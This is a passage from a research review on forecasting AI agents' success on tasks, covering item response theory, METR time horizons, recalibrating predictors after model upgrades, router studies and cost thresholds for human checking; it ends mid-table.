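Adding the two terms assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. When the researchers compared formulas on SWE-bench Verified, addition had an AUROC of 0.939. Using only the higher or only the lower of the two abilities gave 0.937, so the data are weak evidence of how models and scaffolds combine. The researchers expect addition to work less well as developers train models together with their own scaffolds.

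The scaffold abilities are also much less certain than the model abilities. Of the 72 scaffolds in the fit, 46 appear only once. A scaffold that appears only once, with a strong model, tends to get a high ability estimate, and the data are not enough to tell whether that estimate is accurate.

### Estimating the difficulty of a new task

The formula still needs a difficulty for tasks that no agent has attempted. The researchers fit the difficulties of known tasks first, then learn to predict them from 15 ratings of each task, with a weighted sum like that of the linear logistic test model. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the formula does not follow accidents in the data. The ratings come from four sources:

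| Source | Ratings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 10 | How specific the error report is; how much specialist knowledge the task needs |
| Repository (the project's code) | 3 | Size of the codebase; how widely the fix is likely to spread |
| Tests | 1 | How many unusual cases they cover |
| Reference solution | 1 | How complex the change is |

Claude Opus 4.6 produces most of these from the text. For the repository ratings, GPT-5.4 acts as an agent and explores the code with roughly 8 to 15 commands, without trying to solve the task.

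Besides SWE-bench Verified, the study used SWE-bench Pro (harder tasks of the same kind), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line) and GSO (making programs run faster). The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of new case. The last column comes from a fit that included the results being predicted, so it shows the highest AUROC that a single difficulty per task could achieve.

| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Fit that had seen the results |
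|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model-scaffold pairs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
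| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

For new tasks, the baseline predicts success from each agent's average success rate. Its AUROC is 0.72 only because it is calculated across strong and weak agents together. For a single agent, the baseline would make the same prediction for every task, so its AUROC would be 0.5, and the AUROC of the ratings would probably be lower than 0.84.

The higher figure for new pairs, 0.93, comes from forecasts that used task difficulties already known from other agents' results. Each task's average success rate alone gave 0.85. The result is mainly useful to developers who want to test a new pair on fewer tasks. Before the pair has attempted any tasks, the sum of the two abilities is about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks. It is also a good starting point for adaptive testing, though the advantage is gone after about 40 tasks.

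On a whole new benchmark, the predictor scores 0.70 and 0.74, far below the 0.91 of the fit that used the results. Like the predictor, that fit gives each task a single difficulty for all agents. So most of the missing accuracy seems to come from misjudging how hard the new tasks are, and much less from differences in which tasks agents find hard. Even these scores may overstate how well the method works, because when SWE-bench Pro was held out, the training data still contained SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have a similar format.

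The researchers also tried adding text embeddings to the ratings. This slightly improved forecasts for new tasks on three of the four benchmarks but worsened forecasts on held-out benchmarks, lowering the AUROC on SWE-bench Pro from 0.70 to 0.67. Zhou and colleagues also found that ratings generalized to unfamiliar benchmarks better than text features did.

### Without the solution and the tests

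Benchmark designers have a reference solution and tests for every task, but a user who wants to delegate a bug fix usually has neither. The researchers measured how much each source of information adds by giving the raters one more source at a time and choosing the 15 most useful ratings each time.

| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
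| Agent's average only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

With only the description and the repository, the predictor keeps about three-fifths of its improvement over the baseline on SWE-bench Verified and most of it on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It keeps none on GSO, where the hard part is finding a way to speed up the program. A rater who has not seen the solution apparently cannot tell how hard that is.

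These figures are for new tasks from a familiar benchmark. The researchers did not repeat the held-out benchmark experiment without tests and solutions, although that setup would best match the situation of a user with unfamiliar work. Accuracy there is probably below 0.70.

It is also unclear whether demanding tests make a task hard or only show that it is hard. If the tests reject good patches because of unstated requirements, the predictor learns to forecast grading errors. *Agent psychometrics* cites an audit that found such flaws can make measurements of agents' performance wrong by up to 100%.

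### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A user can estimate how long a task would take a person instead of rating it on 15 features. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures difficulty this way. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out a script from a list of files, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) as the task's difficulty.

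An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, on which it succeeds half the time. How long the agent itself takes does not matter. Kwa and colleagues estimate the horizon $h$ by fitting

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is the steepness of the agent's curve. This has the shape of an IRT model with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty, but the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the agents' results.

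OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. For the models in the study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it was five times shorter for o3, the model had an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour one. On the same curve, its chance was 95% or higher only for tasks shorter than four minutes.

Nobody can check such high-reliability figures with the existing tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of errors. If faulty tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

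The 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By spring 2026, the tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models well. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

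A horizon is less informative about a single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% is right on average for these tasks but wrong for most of them individually. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found the same pattern across METR's data. If human time determined the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have had the same outcome every time, but 83% did. Factors other than length decide most of these outcomes, so accounting for them could improve forecasts a lot.

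How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues used real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours and the same steepness as o3 in the example. A maintainer who could do a job in an hour would expect the agent to have an 80% chance of success. But the job would take a contractor 5 to 18 hours, so the agent's chance is between 50% and 25%.

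Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

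### Whether time and difficulty agree

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to AI models' results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks together, then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the time people take to do them. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.81$). Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one would take a person almost two hours.

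This line converts difficulties into times for benchmarks on which nobody has timed people. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92% of the estimates were between half and double the time the first human team took to solve the challenge. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times less accurately from the task descriptions, and their guesses were too high. But Liu and colleagues included only the Cybench challenges that at least one model had solved, and the $R^2$ for these was just 0.45. They also found that horizons double about every six months. This is close to METR's original figure, but it supports that figure only partly independently, because their time scale comes from METR's tasks.

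A user with a new task cannot apply BRIDGE directly, because no model has attempted the task. But BRIDGE suggests that an estimate of human time is a reasonable substitute for difficulty, at least across a wide range of task lengths. METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, and it is easier to get a high $R^2$ over such a range than to tell a 10-minute task from a 20-minute one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* replaces the straight line relating task length to difficulty with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mainly for older models with horizons of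 2 to 15 minutes. The two fits are nearly the same for the strongest models, but the relationship could bend again for tasks that take weeks.

### One scale or many

The main argument for a single scale is that the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two models' results across tasks was about 0.73. In *Agent psychometrics*, one difficulty value per task was enough to reach an AUROC above 0.9 once the results were known. Another advantage of using human time as the scale is that people can estimate and understand it without training in psychometrics.

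*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026), a security benchmark, shows both the uses and the limits of a single scale. The researchers gave 11 agents 250 software projects with inserted security flaws, which the agents had to find and repair without being told what they were. Each agent attempted every task four times, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results.

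| Group of agents | Chance on a task of median difficulty | Chance on a task two units harder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% | 17% |
| Five others | 42% | 9% |

The last column is calculated with the Rasch formula. The fit put the difficulty of 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78 tasks) above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so its predicted chance of succeeding at each one is below 50%. Each ability estimate is for a model and scaffold together. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity each ran only one model, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of those agents' success comes from the scaffold.

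The Rasch model predicts almost the same results for the four leading agents, but they solved different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is luck, because an agent with a 25% chance on each attempt fails all four attempts about a third of the time. The best agent also varied by class of security flaw. GPT-6 Astra was best at cryptography and secrets, for example, with 79.5%. But each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks, so agents this close together would swap places by chance. CWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that agents need a separate ability for each kind of flaw.

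The case for several scales is much stronger across different kinds of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) sees value in human time as a common measure, but it notes that AI models fail at some simple spatial problems and quickly finish other tasks that would take people extremely long. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Time horizons grew similarly across domains but differed in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Human time barely predicted success on questions about videos.

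Tasks of the same length can also differ in how messy they are and how much judgment they need. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and agents did worse on the messier tasks even when the human time was the same. The November 2026 update included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based on time alone would give an agent the same chance on a coding task and a judgment task that take a person equally long.

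## Reusing a predictor when the model is replaced

Every predictor relies on results from particular models, and those models don't stay in use for long. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) points out that providers such as OpenAI retire old versions as they release new ones, so developers who build on a model have to switch.

A new version of the model doesn't change the tasks, so testers can usually keep the demand levels and difficulties, but they have to measure the model's abilities again. For familiar kinds of task, about a hundred results from the new version seem to be enough to rank tasks nearly as well as a fully retrained predictor. The evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar tasks, and in both cases testers need to check the probabilities separately.

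| Part of the predictor | What to do for a new version |
|---|---|
| Demand levels | Keep them, and keep the same rater for new tasks |
| Difficulties from item response theory | Keep most of them, but watch for tasks that have become easier or harder relative to the rest |
| Ability or ability profile | Measure it again |
| Assessor trained on one model's results | Recalibrate or retrain it |
| Activation probe | Train it again, because the new model's activations need not encode anything in the same way |

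### How old forecasts go wrong

Suppose success on a set of tasks depends on one demand, the success curve has a steepness of 1.5, and a new version raises the model's ability from 3.5 to 4.5. A predictor fitted to the old version will still forecast the old success rates.

| Demand level | Old version, and old forecast | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 68% | 90% |
| 4 | 32% | 68% |
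| 5 | 10% | 32% |

The old forecasts still put the tasks in the right order. With equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, their AUROC is 0.85 for the old version of the model and 0.84 for the new one. But the forecasts average 50%, while the new version succeeds 72% of the time, and the calibration error rises from zero to 0.22. Adding 1.5 (the steepness times the gain in ability) to the log-odds of every forecast corrects them at all levels. For example, a forecast of 32% becomes 68%.

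That repair fails if training improves only some abilities. Suppose the old version has an ability of 3 for logic and 4 for knowledge, and the new version has 5 for logic and still 4 for knowledge. Success rises from 18% to 82% on tasks that need level-4 logic and little else, but stays at 50% on tasks that need level-4 knowledge. The old predictor still ranks the knowledge tasks as easier. If there are equal numbers of each type, its AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.32, which is worse than guessing. No adjustment that keeps the forecasts in the same order can raise the AUROC.

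A new model can realistically improve more in some abilities than in others. In Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles, the reasoning models stood out in logic and mathematics, while knowledge mostly increased with model size. Someone who replaces an ordinary model with a reasoning model of the same size should therefore expect something like the second example.

Changing the rater can cause similar errors even if the subject model stays the same. If a new rater puts a level-3 task at level 4, the forecast for the old version drops from 68% to 32%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of language models that mark essays. Their strictness changed in all five comparisons, but not in a consistent direction. Agreement with human markers rose from one version of Sonnet to the next, then fell with the one after. Marking essays differs from rating demands, but the result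 is a good reason to keep one fixed rater. If the provider retires that rater, testers should have the replacement re-rate some of the old tasks before mixing its ratings with the old ones.

### Whether models find the same tasks hard

A simple shift will be enough more often if the same tasks are difficult for different models. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most recent evidence. The study ran 26 models, 20 chosen in June 2026 and six in August, on questions from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, office work and tool use. A Rasch model fitted the results well.

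The researchers then let each model have up to eight specialities in addition to its overall ability. The logarithmic loss fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the formula gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 76% to 79%. The test favoured the specialities, because the researchers worked out each question's features partly from other models' answers to it, which nobody has for a new question.

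This supports keeping old difficulties, but the support is limited because the 26 models differ so much in overall ability, ranging from a small open model at a low reasoning setting to Claude Opus 5. Those differences explain most of the results, which leaves little for specialities to explain. Two successive versions of one model may be nearly equal overall, in which case their specialities account for more of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation can matter when choosing among the strongest models.

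Research on languages shows the same split between difficulty that models share and difficulty specific to one model. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicts how well models solve mathematics problems in a language not used to fit the predictor. The forecast was off by 3.2 percentage points for a language's average difficulty and by 6.0 for one model in that language. Features of the languages accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to a model in a language. The formula predicted that Apertus-70B would solve 75% of the problems in English, but it solved 23%, a shortfall nobody could have predicted from other models' results.

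### Describing a new model by a hundred results

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested directly whether old records help with a new model. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a *reference set*, a small fixed set of tasks that earlier models have already attempted.
2. Train a *generic assessor* on the earlier models' results. Its inputs are features of the task and the list of each model's successes and failures on the reference set.
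3. Run the new model on the reference set only, and give its list of results to the assessor.

The list of results serves as a description of the model. Developers often keep a model's size and training data secret, but anyone with access to the model can obtain this description. In many of the best versions, the task features were similarities between the new task's text embedding and that of each reference task. The assessor can then lower its forecast for a task that resembles reference tasks the new model failed.

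The researchers used two collections of tasks. The first, KindsOfReasoning, has 37,529 tasks from 22 datasets, with results from 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on eight older models, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, used two more to choose the settings, and tested its predictions of the results of four versions of GPT-4. The second was a 4,285-task part of HELM-Lite, a reduced version of HELM, with results from 30 models from many developers. For this collection, they held out all the models from Anthropic and Meta.

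The comparison included predictors that knew more or less about the new model:

| Predictor | What it knows about the new model |
|---|---|
| Specific assessor | Results on thousands of tasks |
| Generic assessor | Results on 100 reference tasks, combined with earlier models' records |
| Reference only | Results on 100 reference tasks, without the earlier records |
| Pooled | Nothing; it treats all the earlier models as if they were one |

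On familiar kinds of task, the specific assessor always had the highest AUROC, with the generic assessor only slightly behind. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat the two simpler predictors, so both the old records and the new results were useful. A randomly chosen reference set worked about as well as one picked by clustering or item response theory, so testers can start without a sophisticated selection method.

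For KindsOfReasoning, using 100 results from each new model is fairly counted as a roughly 30-fold reduction. The specific assessor used 26,270 results per model, about 260 times as many, but in a control experiment, specific assessors trained on a random 3,000 tasks did almost as well as those trained on the full set.

No method was reliably best on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers held out whole groups of datasets, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or legal questions, AUROCs generally fell. In four of the seven tests, at least one of the simpler predictors beat the generic assessor, probably because the generic assessor had overfitted to the training tasks. On arithmetic, the version with a random reference set had an AUROC below 0.4. Even the specific assessor did poorly on some groups, despite having thousands of results from the model it was predicting. The main obstacle there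 was the new kind of task, so testing the new model more on the old tasks would not have solved the problem.

This study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models, since its models go up to GPT-4 and include no reasoning models. Of its two collections, only KindsOfReasoning required predictions for models stronger than any in the training data, as is usual when a developer releases an upgrade. The HELM-Lite training records already included a version of GPT-4, which was generally stronger than the Claude 2 and Llama 2 models in the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their results do not show whether the predicted probabilities were right, which was the problem in the first worked example.

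The figure of 100 reference tasks is a rule of thumb. Performance levelled off at around 100 on the test data, but it peaked at about 30 on the validation data and showed no clear trend on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a hundred results can measure

A reference set can also place a new model on an existing scale. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) first calibrates a scale on many models, then picks a small set of anchor tasks. For a new model it keeps the tasks' values fixed and looks for the ability $\theta$ that makes the anchor results most likely:

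$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} -\big[\,y_k \log P_k(\theta) + (1-y_k)\log(1-P_k(\theta))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of anchor tasks, $y_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $P_k(\theta)$ is the predicted chance of success on task $k$.

With the curve from the first example, the new version's ability can be estimated from the number of reference tasks it solves. Suppose the reference set has 25 tasks at each level from 2 to 5. The old version, with an ability of 3.5, should solve 50 of the 100. If the new version solves 72, its most likely ability is 4.5. The standard error is 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.1 to 4.9, and the forecast success rate on a level-4 task ranges from 55% to 78%. This is precise enough to show that the old forecast of 32% is out of date, but not to settle on a particular success rate.

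A hundred results are far too few for a full ability profile, because they provide only five or six tasks for each of the 18 rubrics. A reference set that small can show that a new version is better overall, but a gain in logic alone may go unnoticed or look like a modest gain in everything. For profiling with fewer tasks than the full collection, Zhou and colleagues suggest their reduced collection of 6,179 tasks. They consider it suitable for engineering decisions and for comparing stages of a model's development, but still recommend the full collection for final results.

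### Predictors that read the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, report much better transfer between models, but their main predictor is given the subject model's answer, which makes it a checker rather than an assessor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on records of eight models answering MMLU questions, then tested it on two other models. In a separate test, they applied it to TriviaQA, a dataset it had not been trained on.

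| What was new | Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (Phi-3-mini) | General | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| | Trained on Phi-3-mini's own results | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| The model (Qwen3-32B) | General | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| | Trained on Qwen3-32B's own results | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| The dataset (TriviaQA) | General | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| | General, after recalibration | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| | Trained on TriviaQA results | 0.895 | 0.023 |

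The predictor worked almost as well when the subject model was replaced. Changing the dataset preserved the ranking but more than tripled the calibration error compared with the tests on new models. Recalibrating on 5% of the new dataset, about 700 answers, removed most of that error without changing the ranking.

The predictor probably transfers easily between models because its input includes their answers. Whether "Canberra" is the capital of Australia does not depend on which model wrote it, so a checker that can verify the fact needs little information about the model. When Xiao and colleagues showed the predictor only the chosen option and hid the name of the model that chose it, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. An assessor has no answer to check, so it needs to be told which model it is forecasting for.

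They also trained versions that see only the question, which makes them true assessors. Training such an assessor on all eight models' records made it 2 percentage points more accurate than training it on one model's, but accuracy was still low. Assessors for Llama3-70B were right about 78% of the time. Predicting success every time would have done as well, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly. Their AUROC of about 0.75 shows that they could still rank questions to some degree.

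When the subject model changes, a team can keep the same underlying language model in its assessor and update only the records the assessor trains on. An assessor built on Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results as well as one built on Llama3-70B itself (AUROCs of 0.753 and 0.747). For Qwen2.5-72B's results, the assessor built on Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than the one built on Llama3-70B (0.763 against 0.732). Across more models, Xiao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from building an assessor on the model it predicts.

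### Why a model's name is not enough

The ADeLe tests held out tasks and whole benchmarks but never a subject model, so their AUROCs don't measure how well a predictor works after the model is upgraded. The closest test to this used a *universal assessor*, which Zhou and colleagues trained on the results of all 15 models together. Its inputs were the 19 demand features and a label for the model.

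It ranked tasks about as well as the separate assessors, but its calibration was somewhat worse, with an average error of 0.020 on familiar tasks and 0.049 on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.011 and 0.037 for the separate assessors. It also cannot handle a new model properly, because the label is just a name. If somebody had used GPT-4o's label to forecast o1's results before o1 was in the data, the forecasts would have averaged about 71% on the collection, while o1 succeeded on 84%. They would also have reflected GPT-4o's strengths and weaknesses rather than o1's. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the label with a description of the model, which results on a reference set provide.

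The generalised-mean formula in the paper's supplement can give forecasts for a new model as soon as someone has measured its abilities, but its best-ranking version has a calibration error of 0.106. There is little reason to accept that error, because measuring the abilities already requires running the new model on thousands of rated tasks, and training an assessor on those results takes seconds.

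The formula in *Agent psychometrics* has a similar limit, since it cannot score a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Even when the model and scaffold both appeared in the data, but not together, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 31% or 69%.

Testing the new model solves this problem, and it can be cheap. The paper compared three ways of measuring a new agent, and they were equally accurate after about 40 tasks. Two of them start with no knowledge of the agent, so they should also work for an entirely new model if the old task difficulties still hold. On SWE-bench Verified, running 40 average tasks would cost $28 to $40.

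### Evidence from routers

Much of the recent work on adding models comes from research on *routers*, programs that send each query to one of several AI models, usually to save money. A router needs an estimate of how well each model will do, and the list of models keeps changing.

*LatentRouter* (2026) left one model out of training, then added it back after running it on some calibration examples. The router chose between models that handle both images and text. The score below is the average benchmark result of the answers the router obtained, so it reflects the choice of model rather than the accuracy of each forecast.

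| Calibration examples from the new model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.781 |
| 64 | 0.789 |
| 128 | 0.793 |
| All available | 0.801 |

The first 64 examples produced 60% of the possible improvement, and 128 produced 73%. This fits the finding that about a hundred results provide much of the benefit. The total possible improvement is small, though, partly because the other models in the pool can compensate for poor predictions about the new one.

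*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) ran a harder test by replacing the three models its router used most. It swapped GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and the ordinary version of the same Qwen3 model. The router had only short written descriptions of the new models. Its score dropped from 59.3% to 54.0%, which was 89% of the score of a router retrained for them.

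A router can keep most of its score after a swap because the new models are good, even if it can't predict which queries they will fail, so the score is weaker evidence of good prediction than it appears. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, and none of them beat choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Some were more than 10 percentage points worse. Wang and colleagues also had trouble predicting difficulty from the query alone. On unfamiliar data, ten times as many training examples did not make their predictor any better at ranking questions from the same source. They suspect that the limit is how much information a query contains about its difficulty.

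### Changed settings and silent updates

Changing a model's settings can make it behave like a new version. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests of GPT-OSS-20B, forecasts calibrated at the low reasoning setting would have been about five points too low at the high setting, even though the model's weights were the same. A new scaffold, a different system prompt or a tighter limit on answer length can have similar effects, so testers should record these settings with every result.

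If a setting changes often, the predictor can take it as an input. *R2-Router* (2026), for example, predicts the quality of each model's answers at 16 different token budgets instead of once per model. It was trained on six models, and five more were then added, each described by its errors on a validation set. On an index of quality across a range of costs, it scored 0.623, compared with 0.590 for a similar router that ignores budgets. This was a fairly easy test, because four of the five new models were related to models already in the pool, such as a larger Qwen mathematics model.

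Providers can also change a model without changing its name. If a provider offers dated versions, such as the GPT-4 releases in the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, using one avoids the problem until the provider retires it. Otherwise, the user can run the reference set at regular intervals and count the tasks whose results have changed.

Suppose 20 out of 100 results differ from last month's, with 15 tasks going from success to failure and five from failure to success. If the model were the same, changes in both directions should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. This comparison would miss an update that improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on equally many others. To detect such an update, the user needs to know how many results usually change when the same version runs twice. If eight usually change, 20 changes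 suggest that the model has changed, even if they split ten and ten.

### A procedure for a new version

These findings suggest the following routine:

1. Keep the old demand ratings, the rater and the marking program as they are, and fix the settings that the new version will have in use.
2. Run the new version on the reference set.
3. Compare its success rate with the old forecasts at each demand level, and then separately for tasks that mainly need knowledge and tasks that mainly need reasoning.
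4. Keep, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the predictor, depending on the pattern.
5. Test the result on tasks that played no part in the repair.

The separate comparison in step 3 matters because errors can cancel. If forecasts are ten points too low for logic tasks and ten points too high for knowledge tasks, the overall calibration may look perfect. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) checks calibration within each topic for this reason. Its transfer tests change the benchmark but keep the answering model fixed, so they test the predictor on new tasks but not on new versions of the model.

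| Pattern in the reference results | Action |
|---|---|
| Success matches the forecasts at every level and for both groups | Keep the predictor |
| Success is above or below the forecasts throughout, but harder tasks still fail more often | Recalibrate |
| The gaps differ between groups, or the order of the tasks has changed | Retrain on new results |
| A retrained predictor still ranks tasks poorly, or nobody can afford enough results to check | Withdraw the forecasts |

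*Recalibration* fits a correction to the old forecasts $p$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the first worked example, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 1. A $\beta$ below 1 means the new version's results follow the old forecasts less closely, so the correction pulls confident forecasts towards the middle. Because this correction has only two numbers to estimate, about a hundred results can be enough. More flexible corrections, like the spline that Xiao and colleagues used, need more data.

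Retraining an assessor to learn the new version's strengths from scratch requires results on thousands of tasks. For familiar tasks, a generic assessor with a reference set is cheaper. If the agent is expensive to run, it may be better to update only the estimate of its overall ability and keep the task difficulties fixed until normal use has produced enough results.

The number of reference tasks limits how small an error the check can detect. With 50 tasks at level 4, the old forecast implies 16 successes. If the new version succeeds on 34, the 95% interval for its success rate is 54% to 79%, so the old forecast is clearly wrong. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a five-point error, because estimating a success rate near 50% to within five points takes about 400 tasks.

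To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time on some kind of task, testers need 59 successes in a row, or more trials if any attempt fails. If a team relies on forecasts above 95% to skip human checks, it should withdraw those forecasts first when the model is replaced and restore them last, regardless of the predictor's average calibration.

The reference set also becomes outdated. If the model in the first example gained another two levels of ability, it would solve about 90% of the level-5 tasks and nearly all the others, so the set would barely measure further progress. Published tasks may also end up in a new version's training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predicted text less well the further its date was from that of their training data, especially when the text was newer, and infers that recent evaluations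 should be better guides to near-future performance. This is only indirect evidence about reference sets, because the paper's finding is about predicting text rather than completing tasks.

Testers can replace a reference set gradually by swapping out a quarter of the tasks at each upgrade and choosing new ones near the limit of what the current version can do. They need to run both the outgoing and incoming versions on the new tasks before the provider retires the outgoing one. The tasks that remain link the new results to the old scale.

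## Using predictions to decide what people must check

Once a team has tested an assessor on the current version of its model, it still has to decide what to do with each forecast. It can accept the model's answer unchecked, have a person check it, or give the task to a person instead of the model.

### From a probability to a decision

The best choice depends on what each option costs. Suppose that running the model costs $1, checking an answer $5 and doing the task by hand $30, and that an error nobody notices costs $130. If $p$ is the chance of success, and the checker notices every error and then redoes the task, the expected costs are:

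| Choice | Expected cost | $p$ = 98% | $p$ = 60% | $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 1 + 130(1 − $p$) | $3.60 | $53 | $118 |
| Run the model and check | 6 + 30(1 − $p$) | $6.60 | $18 | $33 |
| Refuse | 30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Accepting is cheapest if the chance of success is above 95%, and refusing is cheapest if it is below 20%. In between, the team should run the model and check its answer. The threshold for accepting is

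$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L-h}$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $L$ the cost of an unnoticed error and $h$ the cost of doing the task by hand. If an unnoticed error cost $1,030 instead of $130, the threshold would rise to 99.5%.

This rule needs calibrated forecasts. If a task with a 97% forecast has only a 90% chance of success, accepting the answer costs $14 on average, while checking it costs $9. If the forecasts are only reliable for ranking tasks, the team can use the errors it observes to choose the cut-off. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' probabilities were typically poorly calibrated, but that on many tasks the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. These probabilities can still help a team decide when to ignore a model's answer.

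*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies the same idea to safety. A rejection rule stops a system from attempting any task whose estimated chance of harm is above a set limit.

### A batch of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 1,000 tasks. A team accepts the model's work without checking it on the 600 tasks with the highest predicted chance of success, and the model succeeds on 95% of those.

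| | Tasks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
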